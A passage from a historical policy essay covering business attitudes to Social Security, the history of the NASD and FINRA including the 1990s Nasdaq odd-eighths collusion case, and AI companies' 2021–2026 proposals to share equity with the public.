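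Eliot recalled telephoning Senator William King in March 1936 to ask when he wanted the new draft. King laughed and told him to forget it, because Forster had discovered that Social Security had everybody thinking about pensions and was good for his business. Eliot may have simplified the story a little, since Forster still attended a joint hearing on 30 March, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Private Pension Systems* (1936). Hacker and Pierson add that employers became less enthusiastic about the amendment once they saw how closely the federal government would have to regulate an exempt plan.

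### Wanted or tolerated

The political scientist Peter Swenson thinks employers mattered much more than these defeats suggest. His *Capitalists against Markets* (2002) treats capitalists as essential allies of the American welfare state. Suppose one company already spends 4 per cent of its payroll on pensions, a rival spends nothing, and a 3 per cent tax falls on both. The first company cuts its own pension by the amount the government now pays and still spends 4 per cent in all, while the rival's cost rises to 3 per cent. The gap shrinks from four points to one.

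Swenson argues that reformers read signals from certain large employers, designed a law those employers would come to like, and could be bold because they expected the support to follow. He does not claim that employers campaigned for the Act, and he accepts that pressure came from voters and popular movements while much of business was opposed. He cites the recollection of J. Douglas Brown, who helped design the pension, that the council's employers encouraged hesitant cabinet members, and Witte's warning that violent opposition from either management or labour would "mean trouble hereafter". His later evidence is that only 17.3 per cent of executives in a 1939 *Fortune* survey wanted to repeal Social Security, and that the Chamber of Commerce was soon calling for wider coverage.

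Hacker and Pierson answer most of this convincingly. In the same statement, Witte said that an unemployment bill could probably pass even without any employer's support. He also recorded that the Committee had paid little attention to existing company pensions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the plan was built around the firms that had them. Outside the railroads, which expected their own scheme, company pensions covered at most 5 per cent of the workforce, and most offered less than the Act did.

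The later support is ambiguous too. In the *Fortune* survey only 24.3 per cent wanted to keep the law as it was. Business backed the 1939 amendments, which brought forward the first pensions and raised early benefits, mainly because they would shrink a reserve fund that conservatives feared the government would use to control private finance. The Chamber's post-war plan would have given every old person a small minimum pension and abolished the reserve, in order to contain the programme. The Chamber proposed it when politics looked more favourable, but it failed when the Eisenhower administration showed no interest. Employers who kept quiet in the 1930s and proposed cuts when they saw an opening were at least partly accommodating the law rather than supporting it.

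They argue that without a massive decline in business power there would have been no Social Security. To support this, they compare the years before and after 1929, when the same employers went from blocking reform in the states to losing in Washington. But a third of the workforce was unemployed by 1933, and need on that scale might have moved legislators even if employers had kept all their influence. The comparison cannot separate the effect of need from the effect of declining business power. Folsom's 5 per cent is only a guess, and it counts a corner shop the same as General Electric, while Swenson is interested in large firms.

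The sociologist G. William Domhoff argues that people he calls corporate moderates played a direct part in creating the Act. His main evidence is the role of Stewart's firm, along with that of experts such as Brown, whose university research section had Rockefeller money. Hacker and Pierson reply that it is difficult to name one significant provision that Stewart's firm suggested, and that an expert with a corporate grant does not necessarily share the donor's views. The council's votes support Hacker and Pierson, because Stewart and all five employers wanted the same thing on unemployment insurance and did not get it.

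Swenson's argument is stronger for the years after 1935. Companies rewrote their pension plans to subtract the federal benefit from the pensions they had promised. Because the first retirees received far more from the federal program than they had paid in, it covered part of the companies' pension costs for free. Wartime tax breaks for pensions and postwar union demands led many more firms to adopt such plans, and these firms gained when Congress raised the federal pension. Hacker and Pierson accept all this but argue that the law itself gave employers these new interests, and the evidence fits their account better.

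### The Swedish comparison

Swenson developed his argument by comparing America with Sweden, where the Social Democrats took office in 1932 and built a far larger welfare state. In December 1938 the Swedish employers' confederation and the main union federation signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden, a resort near Stockholm. It required negotiation before any strike or lockout, set a procedure for dismissals, and protected third parties from disputes. The state was not a party to it. Earlier that year Roosevelt had sent a commission chaired by Swope to study Swedish and British labour relations.

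Swenson argues that American and Swedish employers supported social policy for different reasons. American companies that paid well wanted to impose costs on rivals that paid badly. Swedish employers, organised in one strong confederation, wanted to avoid bidding against one another for workers, so they favoured agreed wages and, later, state benefits, which companies could not use to poach workers. He also argues that Swedish export manufacturers tacitly sided with the Social Democrats against the highly paid building trades in the 1930s, and that the party met little serious opposition from business.

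In *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, the Swedish sociologist Korpi (2006) uses archival evidence to challenge Swenson's account of Swedish employers. From 1933 to 1953 the heads of Sweden's five largest multinational companies met as the Directors' Club, which tried to get the Social Democrats out of office. Sigfrid Edström, a leading member, also chaired the employers' confederation and is one of Swenson's examples of a consensus-builder. In the 1940s the confederation secretly gave money from its strike funds to the Conservative and Liberal parties. Korpi concludes that these employers allied themselves against the left.

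Korpi also objects that Swenson infers employers' preferences from what they accepted, then uses those supposed preferences to explain why they accepted the reforms. Korpi prefers to ask who first proposed a reform, and he separates protagonists from those who consented later and those who never consented. Swenson himself found that employers in both countries rarely initiated reforms.

Korpi's archival evidence is less decisive on Saltsjöbaden. A company can fund an opposition party and still find a particular agreement useful, and Swedish employers had accepted the unions' right to organise as early as 1906, when the left was weak. By 1938 they also had a reason to settle that Americans would recognise. A government inquiry had suggested that the two sides regulate themselves, and the obvious alternative was legislation. In *Bringing Power Back In*, a review of this research, Paster points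 out that scholars since the 1990s have concentrated on what business wants and neglected how much power it has. Saltsjöbaden is hard to explain without considering both what employers wanted and how much power they had.

### What the pension did for the old

The federal pension stayed small for its first fifteen years. Monthly payments began in January 1940. With business support, Congress repeatedly postponed the planned tax increases, which kept benefits down. At the end of 1949 the average retired worker drew about $26 a month, and more old people lived on means-tested assistance than on the insurance that had been projected to replace it.

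The 1950 amendments raised benefits by an average of 77 per cent and brought in about ten million more workers, including regularly employed farm and domestic workers and many of the self-employed. Only one member of the House voted against the final version, compared with 33 against the original bill, according to the Social Security Administration's *Vote Tallies*. Businesses mounted little organised opposition, and employers with their own pension plans saved money.

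The official poverty rate among Americans aged 65 and over was about 35 per cent in 1959 and about 10 per cent in 2000. Pensions may explain the fall, but higher earnings may too, because each generation reached old age having earned more than the last. In 2004 the economists Gary Engelhardt and Jonathan Gruber separated the two effects by using a mistake in the law. In 1972 Congress tied benefits to inflation with a formula that in effect counted price rises twice, and in 1977 it corrected the formula for people born from 1917 on. Benefits therefore rose quickly from one birth year to the next and then dropped, for reasons unrelated to people's savings or health.

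Engelhardt and Gruber estimated that a 10 per cent rise in Social Security benefits reduced poverty among the old by about 10 per cent. At that rate, the growth in benefits would explain the entire fall of 17 percentage points that they measured between 1967 and 2000. Their data start in the late 1960s, so the estimate does not cover the programme's first three decades, and it compares larger pensions with smaller ones rather than with none. Much of the growth came from four increases that Congress voted between 1967 and 1972, the last of which was 20 per cent. Swope and Teagle had left the council long before then.

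## Securities dealers and supervised self-regulation, 1933 to today

The Supreme Court's Schechter decision ended the industry codes in May 1935, but the investment bankers wanted to keep theirs, and the government helped them. The body that grew out of their code, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes and enforces rules for nearly every stockbroker in America. It is the only corporatist institution of the New Deal that lasted, and AI executives now cite it as a model for their own industry.

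### From the code to the Maloney Act

The code covered the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares and bonds directly with each other and with the public instead of on an exchange. Most of these firms were small and had lost business to dishonest newcomers and to rivals who paid secret rebates. Their trade association, which dated from 1912, had no power to punish anyone, and many members preferred it that way. Some 2,200 dealers approved the code and only 44 objected, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, a history based on the industry's own papers. Under the code, the industry examined salesmen for competence. The code protected investors from dishonest dealers, but it also limited price competition, because regional officials stopped dealers from offering discounts.

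After Schechter, Roosevelt's officials asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had regulated the exchanges since 1934, to enforce the code itself. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* records that the SEC preferred an independent body that would regulate its own members. Its chairman, Joseph Kennedy, wanted as much of the discipline as possible to be "self-imposed".

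The SEC also considered a harsher rule that would have made every firm choose between working as a broker, who buys and sells on a customer's behalf, and as a dealer, who trades with its own money. Many firms did both, and a firm in both roles can profit by giving its customer a poor price. The SEC settled for making firms tell customers which role they were playing. This let firms keep the arrangement they valued most, which was central to their worst scandal sixty years later.

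Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill in January 1938 that the SEC had largely drafted. A committee of mostly large firms then spent months negotiating changes, such as replacing "violated" with "willfully violated". The committee had a strong position because the SEC's staff admitted they lacked detailed knowledge of the over-the-counter trade. Roosevelt signed the Maloney Act on 25 June 1938. The industry had supplied the idea and the working example and had rewritten parts of the SEC's text, so the Act was business-authored in substance, though less completely than the codes.

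The Act let an association of dealers register with the SEC and then make binding rules for its members. Unlike the codes, those rules could not fix minimum profits, prices or commissions. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said the government would keep its shotgun behind the door, loaded and well oiled, and hope never to use it.

Membership was voluntary, but the Act allowed members to refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out had to trade on the same terms as the public. Small firms feared that "large Eastern houses" would run the new body and considered forming regional ones. Douglas told the organisers to build from the bottom up, and the SEC insisted on fresh elections for its officers. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered on 7 August 1939 and had 2,616 firms by the end of the year. The Act's framers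 had expected several competing associations, but the NASD was the only one for decades. By 1962 about 4,750 of the country's 5,785 registered firms belonged. Congress did not generally require membership until 1983, according to Joseph Hoefer's opinion column *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

### Fixed commissions, to 1975

The New York Stock Exchange was also an SRO, and its brokers had agreed on minimum commissions since 1792. Congress let the exchanges continue this in 1934 but gave the SEC power to change the rates. In the early 1960s a customer paid $39 to buy 100 shares at $40 and $3,900 to buy 10,000, although the larger order did not take a hundred times as much work. Mutual funds often told their brokers to pass more than half of the commission to other firms that had done the funds favours. The brokers still wanted the business, so the commission was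 far above their costs.

In 1968 the Justice Department told the SEC that fixed commission rates were unnecessary. The SEC held long hearings, allowed negotiated rates on the largest orders in 1971, and abolished fixed rates on 1 May 1975. Commissions soon fell steeply for large investors, and discount brokers such as Charles Schwab later offered lower rates to small ones.

Private antitrust suits had failed. In June 1975, the Supreme Court ruled in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions because Congress had put them under the SEC's control. Public supervision had therefore protected a price-fixing agreement from the courts for about forty years, until the SEC stopped tolerating it.

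### The missing eighths

In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, a computer network that displayed dealers' prices for over-the-counter shares. Dealers called market makers posted a bid, the price at which they would buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which they would sell. The inside spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask among all dealers. If one dealer quotes $20 and $20¾, another $20¼ and $21, and a third $20½ and $21¼, the inside spread is a quarter, from $20½ to $20¾. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at those prices would lose $250. Prices could move in eighths of a dollar, so a 12.5-cent spread was possible and would have halved the loss.

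Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined the inside quotes of 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq shares throughout 1991. For 70 of them, including Apple and Lotus, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Without odd eighths, the spread cannot be smaller than a quarter of a dollar. Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, summarises a comparison of the 100 Nasdaq shares with 100 of similar price and company size on the New York and American exchanges, in which odd eighths made up fewer than 16 per cent of all Nasdaq quotes and more than 40 per cent of quotes on the exchanges. In the 70 shares, odd-eighth quotes lasted less than two minutes on average, while even ones lasted 20 to 35.

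Spreads are naturally wider for shares that trade rarely or have volatile prices, because holding them is riskier for dealers. Christie and Schultz found that trading volume, volatility, company size and share price could not explain the pattern. They concluded that the dealers were implicitly colluding but said they had no conclusive proof. Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, did not dispute the figures but called the study "slanderous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994).

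Newspapers reported the story on 26 May 1994. In a later paper with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began quoting odd eighths the next day, and that spreads in those shares fell by nearly half.

Some economists still doubted that so many dealers could collude. The average Nasdaq share had eleven market makers, popular ones had fifty or more, and new firms could enter easily. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior finance scholars, said it was sceptical that collusion could last. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offered preference trading as an innocent explanation. Brokers often sent orders to a dealer by prior arrangement, and that dealer only had to match the best price on the screen. A dealer who posted a better price would therefore attract few new orders, so dealers had little reason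 to post one.

Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied 472 companies that moved from Nasdaq to one of the exchanges. Spreads dropped immediately for the shares whose dealers had avoided odd eighths and hardly changed for the others. If something about the companies had caused the wide spreads, they should have stayed wide after the move. The test is good, although Barclay was a paid consultant to investors suing the dealers. It does not rule out Godek's explanation, since the exchanges handled orders differently from Nasdaq, but the recordings of dealers' telephone calls were harder to explain away.

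### What the tapes contained

The SEC opened a formal inquiry in autumn 1994, took testimony from traders, and listened to thousands of hours of recordings of their telephone calls. In August 1996 the SEC described a pricing rule that traders had learned from their seniors. Dealers whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart had to move their prices in quarters of a dollar. Only dealers with a narrower gap could use eighths. Before May 1994 more than 80 per cent of the domestic shares on Nasdaq's main list, over 3,200 of them, fitted the rule.

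Traders who broke the quoting convention got angry calls, and some found that other dealers refused to trade with them. According to the Justice Department (1996), an offender might be told, "You're spoiling it for everybody." One trader said he had obeyed the convention as a junior trader because "I wanted to be accepted".

The dealers also traded with one another on Instinet, a private system that the public could not see. There the same firms quoted the same shares in odd and even eighths about equally often, and 85 per cent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. They had good reason to keep these better prices off Nasdaq. A dealer normally filled his customers' orders himself at the best price on the Nasdaq screen, even if another dealer had posted it. One dealer's narrower quote therefore cut the profits of every other dealer in that share, which gave them a reason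 to telephone even a stranger about his quote. Godek's preference trading explains why few dealers wanted to narrow their quotes, but not why they had to punish those who did.

The screen made the punishment possible by showing each dealer's name beside his price. Hardwood makers in the 1920s had needed daily sales reports to catch a cheat, but Nasdaq dealers could do it in seconds. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, and saw evidence that anticompetitive habits had survived the scandal.

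### What the dealers' association knew

The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the rule on 27 June 1990, with NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff present. Members described it as an "ethic" and mentioned the telephone calls. The committee, which consisted largely of market makers, decided that a trade association for traders should deal with it. In 1992 a senior NASD executive studied the widening spreads and sent his superiors a memorandum recommending protection from harassment for dealers who offered better prices. The NASD did not investigate. When *Forbes* described the calls in 1993, the same executive told his colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

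Dealers had a majority on the NASD's board and on the local committees that ran its discipline. Those committees decided whether staff could bring a case, judged the case, and decided which firms could join. This made enforcement lopsided. Dealers hated the small firms that used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade against dealers who were slow to update their prices. The NASD set up a special telephone number for complaints about that system and gave the firms surprise examinations. Its New York committee delayed membership applications from people who looked likely to trade that way, and imposed conditions that the NASD's own rules did not allow.

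Dealers who refused to trade at their posted prices faced less enforcement. Against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest firms, the NASD brought two formal cases for such refusals in 1991, two in 1992 and none in 1993. It also asked member firms to rate its examiners, as part of a "customer service" policy.

The SEC had known of these practices since at least 1963, when its Special Study found that over-the-counter dealers shared customers' secrets, failed to honour quotes, and used committees to keep spreads wide. In 1996 the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct.

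### Who paid, and what changed

The Justice Department sued 24 leading firms in July 1996 and settled the same day. The firms agreed to stop enforcing the quoting rule, to record up to 70 hours a week of their traders' calls, and to let government lawyers arrive unannounced to listen. The department had no legal power to collect damages or penalties in such a case.

Investors had sued separately in 1994. In November 1998 a federal judge approved a $1.03 billion settlement from 37 brokerages, which denied wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd*. The money went to about 1.25 million claimants who had traded any of 1,659 shares between May 1989 and July 1996, according to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000), an average of about $820 each before legal fees. The settlement probably did not cover investors' losses. Nasdaq's volume in 1994 was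 74 billion shares, and if the quoting rule cost the public only one cent a share on half of them, the loss for that year alone was $370 million.

The SEC censured the NASD, which did not admit the findings. The NASD promised to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put its regulators in a separate company from the Nasdaq market. Professional hearing officers would run disciplinary cases, and the local committees could no longer block those cases. From 2000 the NASD sold Nasdaq in stages, which ended the conflict between running a market and policing it.

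From 20 January 1997 the SEC also phased in its Order Handling Rules. If the best dealer was bidding $20, a customer bidding $20⅛ could now have that price shown on the screen and compete with the dealers directly. Dealers who offered better prices on systems like Instinet had to make them public too. Eisenbeiss found that spreads narrowed afterwards in Microsoft and Cisco, two of the most heavily traded shares.

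### Why it took outsiders

Two junior professors with no official powers were the first to expose the rule. They could do so because Nasdaq had recorded every quote and sold the records. Christie, one of the two, later marvelled in Vanderbilt's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd* that nobody else had systematically looked at the raw data. The NASD had the same data and more, and its executives had worked out much of the answer by 1992.

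But the professors could show only a pattern. The proof that dealers had enforced it came from telephone recordings that the SEC subpoenaed, and only the SEC could order changes inside the NASD. The lawsuits that recovered money were brought under antitrust law. That law could apply to the quoting rule, though it had not applied to fixed commissions, because the SEC had never approved the rule. An industry that wants protection from antitrust law under a supervised system is asking for the immunity the exchanges had before 1975. That immunity is safe for the public only if the supervisor examines the rules it approves.

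### FINRA today, and the argument over it

In 2007 the NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's supervision of its member firms and became FINRA. Every firm that trades securities with the public must join. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, a law student's proposal to copy the model, describes how it works:

- Members' fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion.
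- Most of the directors must be independent of the industry. Of the seats that member firms fill by election, small and large firms have three each.
- The SEC must approve a substantial new rule after public comment, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, but the SEC can reverse it within 60 days.
- FINRA examines firms and can order fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent ban. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

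Supporters of self-regulation usually argue first that people who work in a market notice things that officials miss, and the SEC's staff did not understand the over-the-counter market in 1938. The Nasdaq case weakens this argument, because the members of the Trading Committee fully understood the quoting rule and the matter stayed private because of that knowledge.

Funding is a stronger point, because FINRA does not have to ask Congress for money each year. A hostile or distracted Congress therefore cannot quietly underfund it, as Theodore Roosevelt feared would happen to meat inspection. FINRA can also pay market salaries. But it may come to see the firms that pay it as customers, as the NASD did.

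FINRA can write rules quickly, but that speed is useful only when its members want the rule. The SEC (1997) approved part of the NASD's changes for the Order Handling Rules on 10 January 1997, less than eight weeks after the NASD filed them, though the SEC had needed only about a year to propose and adopt the underlying rules. The NASD's committee discussed the retaliatory telephone calls in 1990, but the NASD did not promise an explicit rule against such retaliation until 1996, when it settled with the SEC.

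Critics complain that FINRA is not transparent enough and that it keeps the fines it imposes, which gives it a reason to impose them. People FINRA investigates also lack the protection against self-incrimination they would have if a government agency questioned them. Supervised self-regulation has a mixed record on fraud. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran an enormous swindle until 2008, and neither FINRA nor the SEC caught him. Afterwards FINRA created an office for whistleblowers.

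Small firms have the most obvious grievance, since fixed compliance costs burden them most. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and has just over 3,200 now. Its rules may have contributed to the decline, but so did the financial crisis, mergers, disappearing commissions and the move of many brokers into investment advice, which FINRA does not regulate. The evidence from the 1990s is more damaging because the association deliberately delayed applications from firms that its leading members disliked.

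### FINRA in the courts

Schechter left open how much government power a private body may hold, and the Maloney Act only partly answered that question. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private group help regulate only if a public agency has real control over it. Potter's *FINRA* cites a 1977 federal appeals court decision that upheld the NASD's position. Recent challengers have had more success.

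In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine Securities, a small brokerage, $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA exercises government power, so its officers must be appointed as the Constitution requires, and that if FINRA is private, it has too much power. The second argument worked in November 2024, when the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. An expelled firm cannot trade and would probably be out of business before the SEC decided. The law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the judges agreed on the expulsion ruling but split 2–1 on FINRA's broader authority.

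The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the Justice Department opposed the appeal because it considered the case an "especially poor vehicle for review", not because it considered FINRA's structure sound. FINRA changed its rules on expulsion. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and held that it is a private entity, so the rules for appointing federal officers do not apply. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) adds that the remaining claim, that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, belonged in an appeals court.

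Alpine plans to appeal, and two other brokerages sued FINRA in Delaware on 1 April, as InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (2026) reported. In March, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled for FINRA in another case, which Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* calls a procedural win with a substantive warning. To defend itself, FINRA must now show that it is private enough to be exempt from the rules for government officers and supervised closely enough to use government power. Each time a court requires the SEC to review a FINRA decision before it takes effect, FINRA's legal position improves but its work slows.

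## AI companies' proposals for sharing wealth, 2021–2026

Since 2021 the heads of AI companies have offered the public part ownership of their companies, whereas the packers offered inspected meat and the utilities offered regulated prices. The AI leaders' plans range from a compulsory yearly tax to a gift of one share per child. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would take half of each large AI company. As of late October 2026, nobody outside the companies had received a share under any of these plans.

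### A yearly levy paid in shares

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the most detailed company plan in March 2021, in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. Altman (2021) expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and to move power from workers to owners, so he wanted to tax capital instead of wages. His American Equity Fund would have two sources of income:

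- Companies above a certain valuation, which he did not specify, would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value every year in shares, most simply by issuing new ones.
- Owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value every year in dollars.

Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of money and shares to use as they liked. Altman estimated that it would reach about $13,500 per adult within ten years, and his assumptions roughly reproduce the figure:

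1. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. If both doubled in a decade, the total would be $160 trillion.
2. The tax itself would lower those values by 15 per cent, to $136 trillion.
3. A levy of 2.5 per cent on that raises $3.4 trillion a year.
4. Divided among 250 million adults, it comes to $13,600.

The payment depends heavily on values doubling. Without the doubling, but with the 15 per cent fall, it would be $6,800. Land supplies more than a third of the money, and a family with land worth $200,000 would owe $5,000 a year on it.

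Altman preferred a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also thought that citizens who owned shares would want companies to do well. He admitted that a company might respond to the tax by paying its shareholders money it should reinvest.

The full rate would apply only once the economy had grown by half after the law passed. Growth of that size had taken 13 years up to 2019. Altman also suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax, so that voters could not keep voting themselves more money. The plan would probably have needed an amendment anyway, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example of a direct tax.

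### What OpenAI's 2026 paper left open

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published five years later, covers far more subjects but commits to much less. Its proposed public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use their products, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to finance the fund. Gardels suggested the levy Altman proposed in 2021, which OpenAI's proposal had not adopted.

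Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as suggesting "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", higher taxes on corporate income, or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", along with "taxes related to automated labor". The quoted passage gives no rates. The concern is that automation could reduce tax revenue. A worker on $60,000 and the employer together pay about $9,200 a year in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare. If software replaces the worker, those payments stop, and the tax on the company's extra profit may not make up the loss.

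According to The Decoder, OpenAI also wants employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay in temporary pilots, and to keep the shorter week if productivity holds up. A worker who earned $1,000 for 40 hours would earn the same for 32, so her hourly pay would rise from $25 to $31.25. Her employer would break even only if she produced 25 per cent more per hour. Many companies might manage that with AI, but they would also be free to keep the 40-hour week and the extra output.

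The list also includes benefits that move with workers from job to job, and cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold. A threshold would suit the uncertainty because the government would spend nothing extra until jobs had disappeared. But its value would depend on where Congress set it and how officials decided that AI had caused the disruption.

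A few of the ideas would also benefit OpenAI's business. A "Right to AI" would treat access to the technology as essential infrastructure, and any government that guaranteed access would have to buy it from a provider. Public–private projects to expand the electricity grid would help power OpenAI's data centres.

OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its own services. In an update, OpenAI said that by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun to choose grant recipients.

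### Five per cent or fifty

In early June 2026 Sanders announced that he wanted the public to own half of the leading AI companies. Altman asked to see him, and they talked for nearly an hour. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Altman said he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50 per cent.

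OpenAI's figure was smaller. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had been discussing a government stake with the White House for more than a year. Under the terms then being discussed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI would donate between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity to seed a public wealth fund, at no cost to taxpayers. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, adds that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent as well. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks.

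President Trump described the idea as one in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". His administration had already acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, though it had put $8.9 billion into that company. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the OpenAI plan was still preliminary in October and would probably need approval from Congress.

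The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on 18 June as S. 4825, would impose a tax rather than seek donations. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) sets out the main terms. An AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales would transfer half its equity to the fund once. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, and the tax would apply only to the AI business. The fund could not sell its shares or use its money to bail out AI companies.

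The tax would also apply to shares that a company issued later, including those it gave to employees. Otherwise a company could dilute the public's holding. Suppose the fund receives 500 million of a company's 1 billion shares, and the company then issues another billion. Without this rule, the fund's stake would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. Under the bill, the fund would receive half of the new shares and keep its 50 per cent stake.

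Seven commissioners, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. They would vote its shares and put the government's representatives on company boards. Sanders wants them to block decisions that would cause widespread job losses, a power he thinks Altman's version lacks. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists the commissioners' goals as worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These will often conflict, and the commissioners would decide which to put first. If the Senate agreed, a President could fill the commission with people who shared his views on AI, and they would hold half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

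*AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a report by Congress's non-partisan Congressional Research Service, covers both the industry's plans and Sanders's bill. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) relays the report's main legal warning, that companies or their shareholders could challenge a compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. One obvious ground is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. Shareholders would argue that a law seizing half of a company does this, whatever Congress calls it. They might also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. The bill labels the levy an excise, a kind of tax exempt from this requirement, but a court would look at what the levy does. Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely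 to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Anthropic's fund and Musk's shares for children

Anthropic made its own offer on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If its stockholders agree, the company will commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion and the steps $500 billion each, a company worth $2 trillion could have put 9 per cent of its shares, worth $180 billion, into the fund. If the board chose to add nothing, the figure would be $100 billion.

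Anthropic will own the fund outright as a limited liability company, which can give money to charities or directly to people. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It counts about 20 per cent of its shares as dedicated to the public good, but most of these come from earlier pledges by its founders and employees.

An LLC also leaves the company in control. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) note in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that a private foundation must distribute at least 5 per cent of its endowment's value each year, while an LLC has no minimum and has to disclose less. The company gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the pledge was more "an intention to do things in the future" than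 an act.

The accounting supports him. When a subsidiary holds its parent's shares, the parent's accounts treat them much like unissued shares. Existing shareholders give something up only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also generally bars a corporation from voting its own shares, even through a subsidiary, so the fund's shares may carry no votes while Anthropic owns the fund. The company promised more details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

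Elon Musk responded by urging Anthropic to give shares "directly to the public". On 19 October he pledged that in 2027 every American child would receive a share of SpaceX, his rocket company, which also owns his AI business. VandeHei and Allen put the cost at $10.5 billion. With about 73 million Americans under 18, that comes to $144 a child. Musk called it the "first of many" but did not explain how the plan would work.

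A likely channel is Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts for children. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and her husband had pledged in July to give about $320 million in shares to 2 million children through them, or $160 each. But the 2025 law that created the accounts limits them to funds that track a broad index of American shares. Unless Congress changes that, someone would have to sell the SpaceX shares first, and the children would own index funds instead.

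| | Does it bind? | Who votes the shares | Who chooses the recipients | Transferred by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's levy, 2021 | Yes, if Congress passed it | Not addressed | The law: all adult citizens | Nothing |
| OpenAI's wealth fund, April 2026 | No | Left open | Policymakers: all citizens suggested | Nothing |
| Altman's 5% stake, 2026 | Only after a final agreement | No settled terms | Probably Congress | Nothing |
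| Anthropic's fund, October 2026 | Only if stockholders approve; additions optional | Perhaps nobody | Anthropic | Nothing to outsiders |
| Musk's shares, October 2026 | No | No details | Musk: all American children | Nothing |
| Sanders bill, June 2026 | Yes, if it passed and survived in court | Seven public commissioners | Congress | Nothing |

### What each plan would pay

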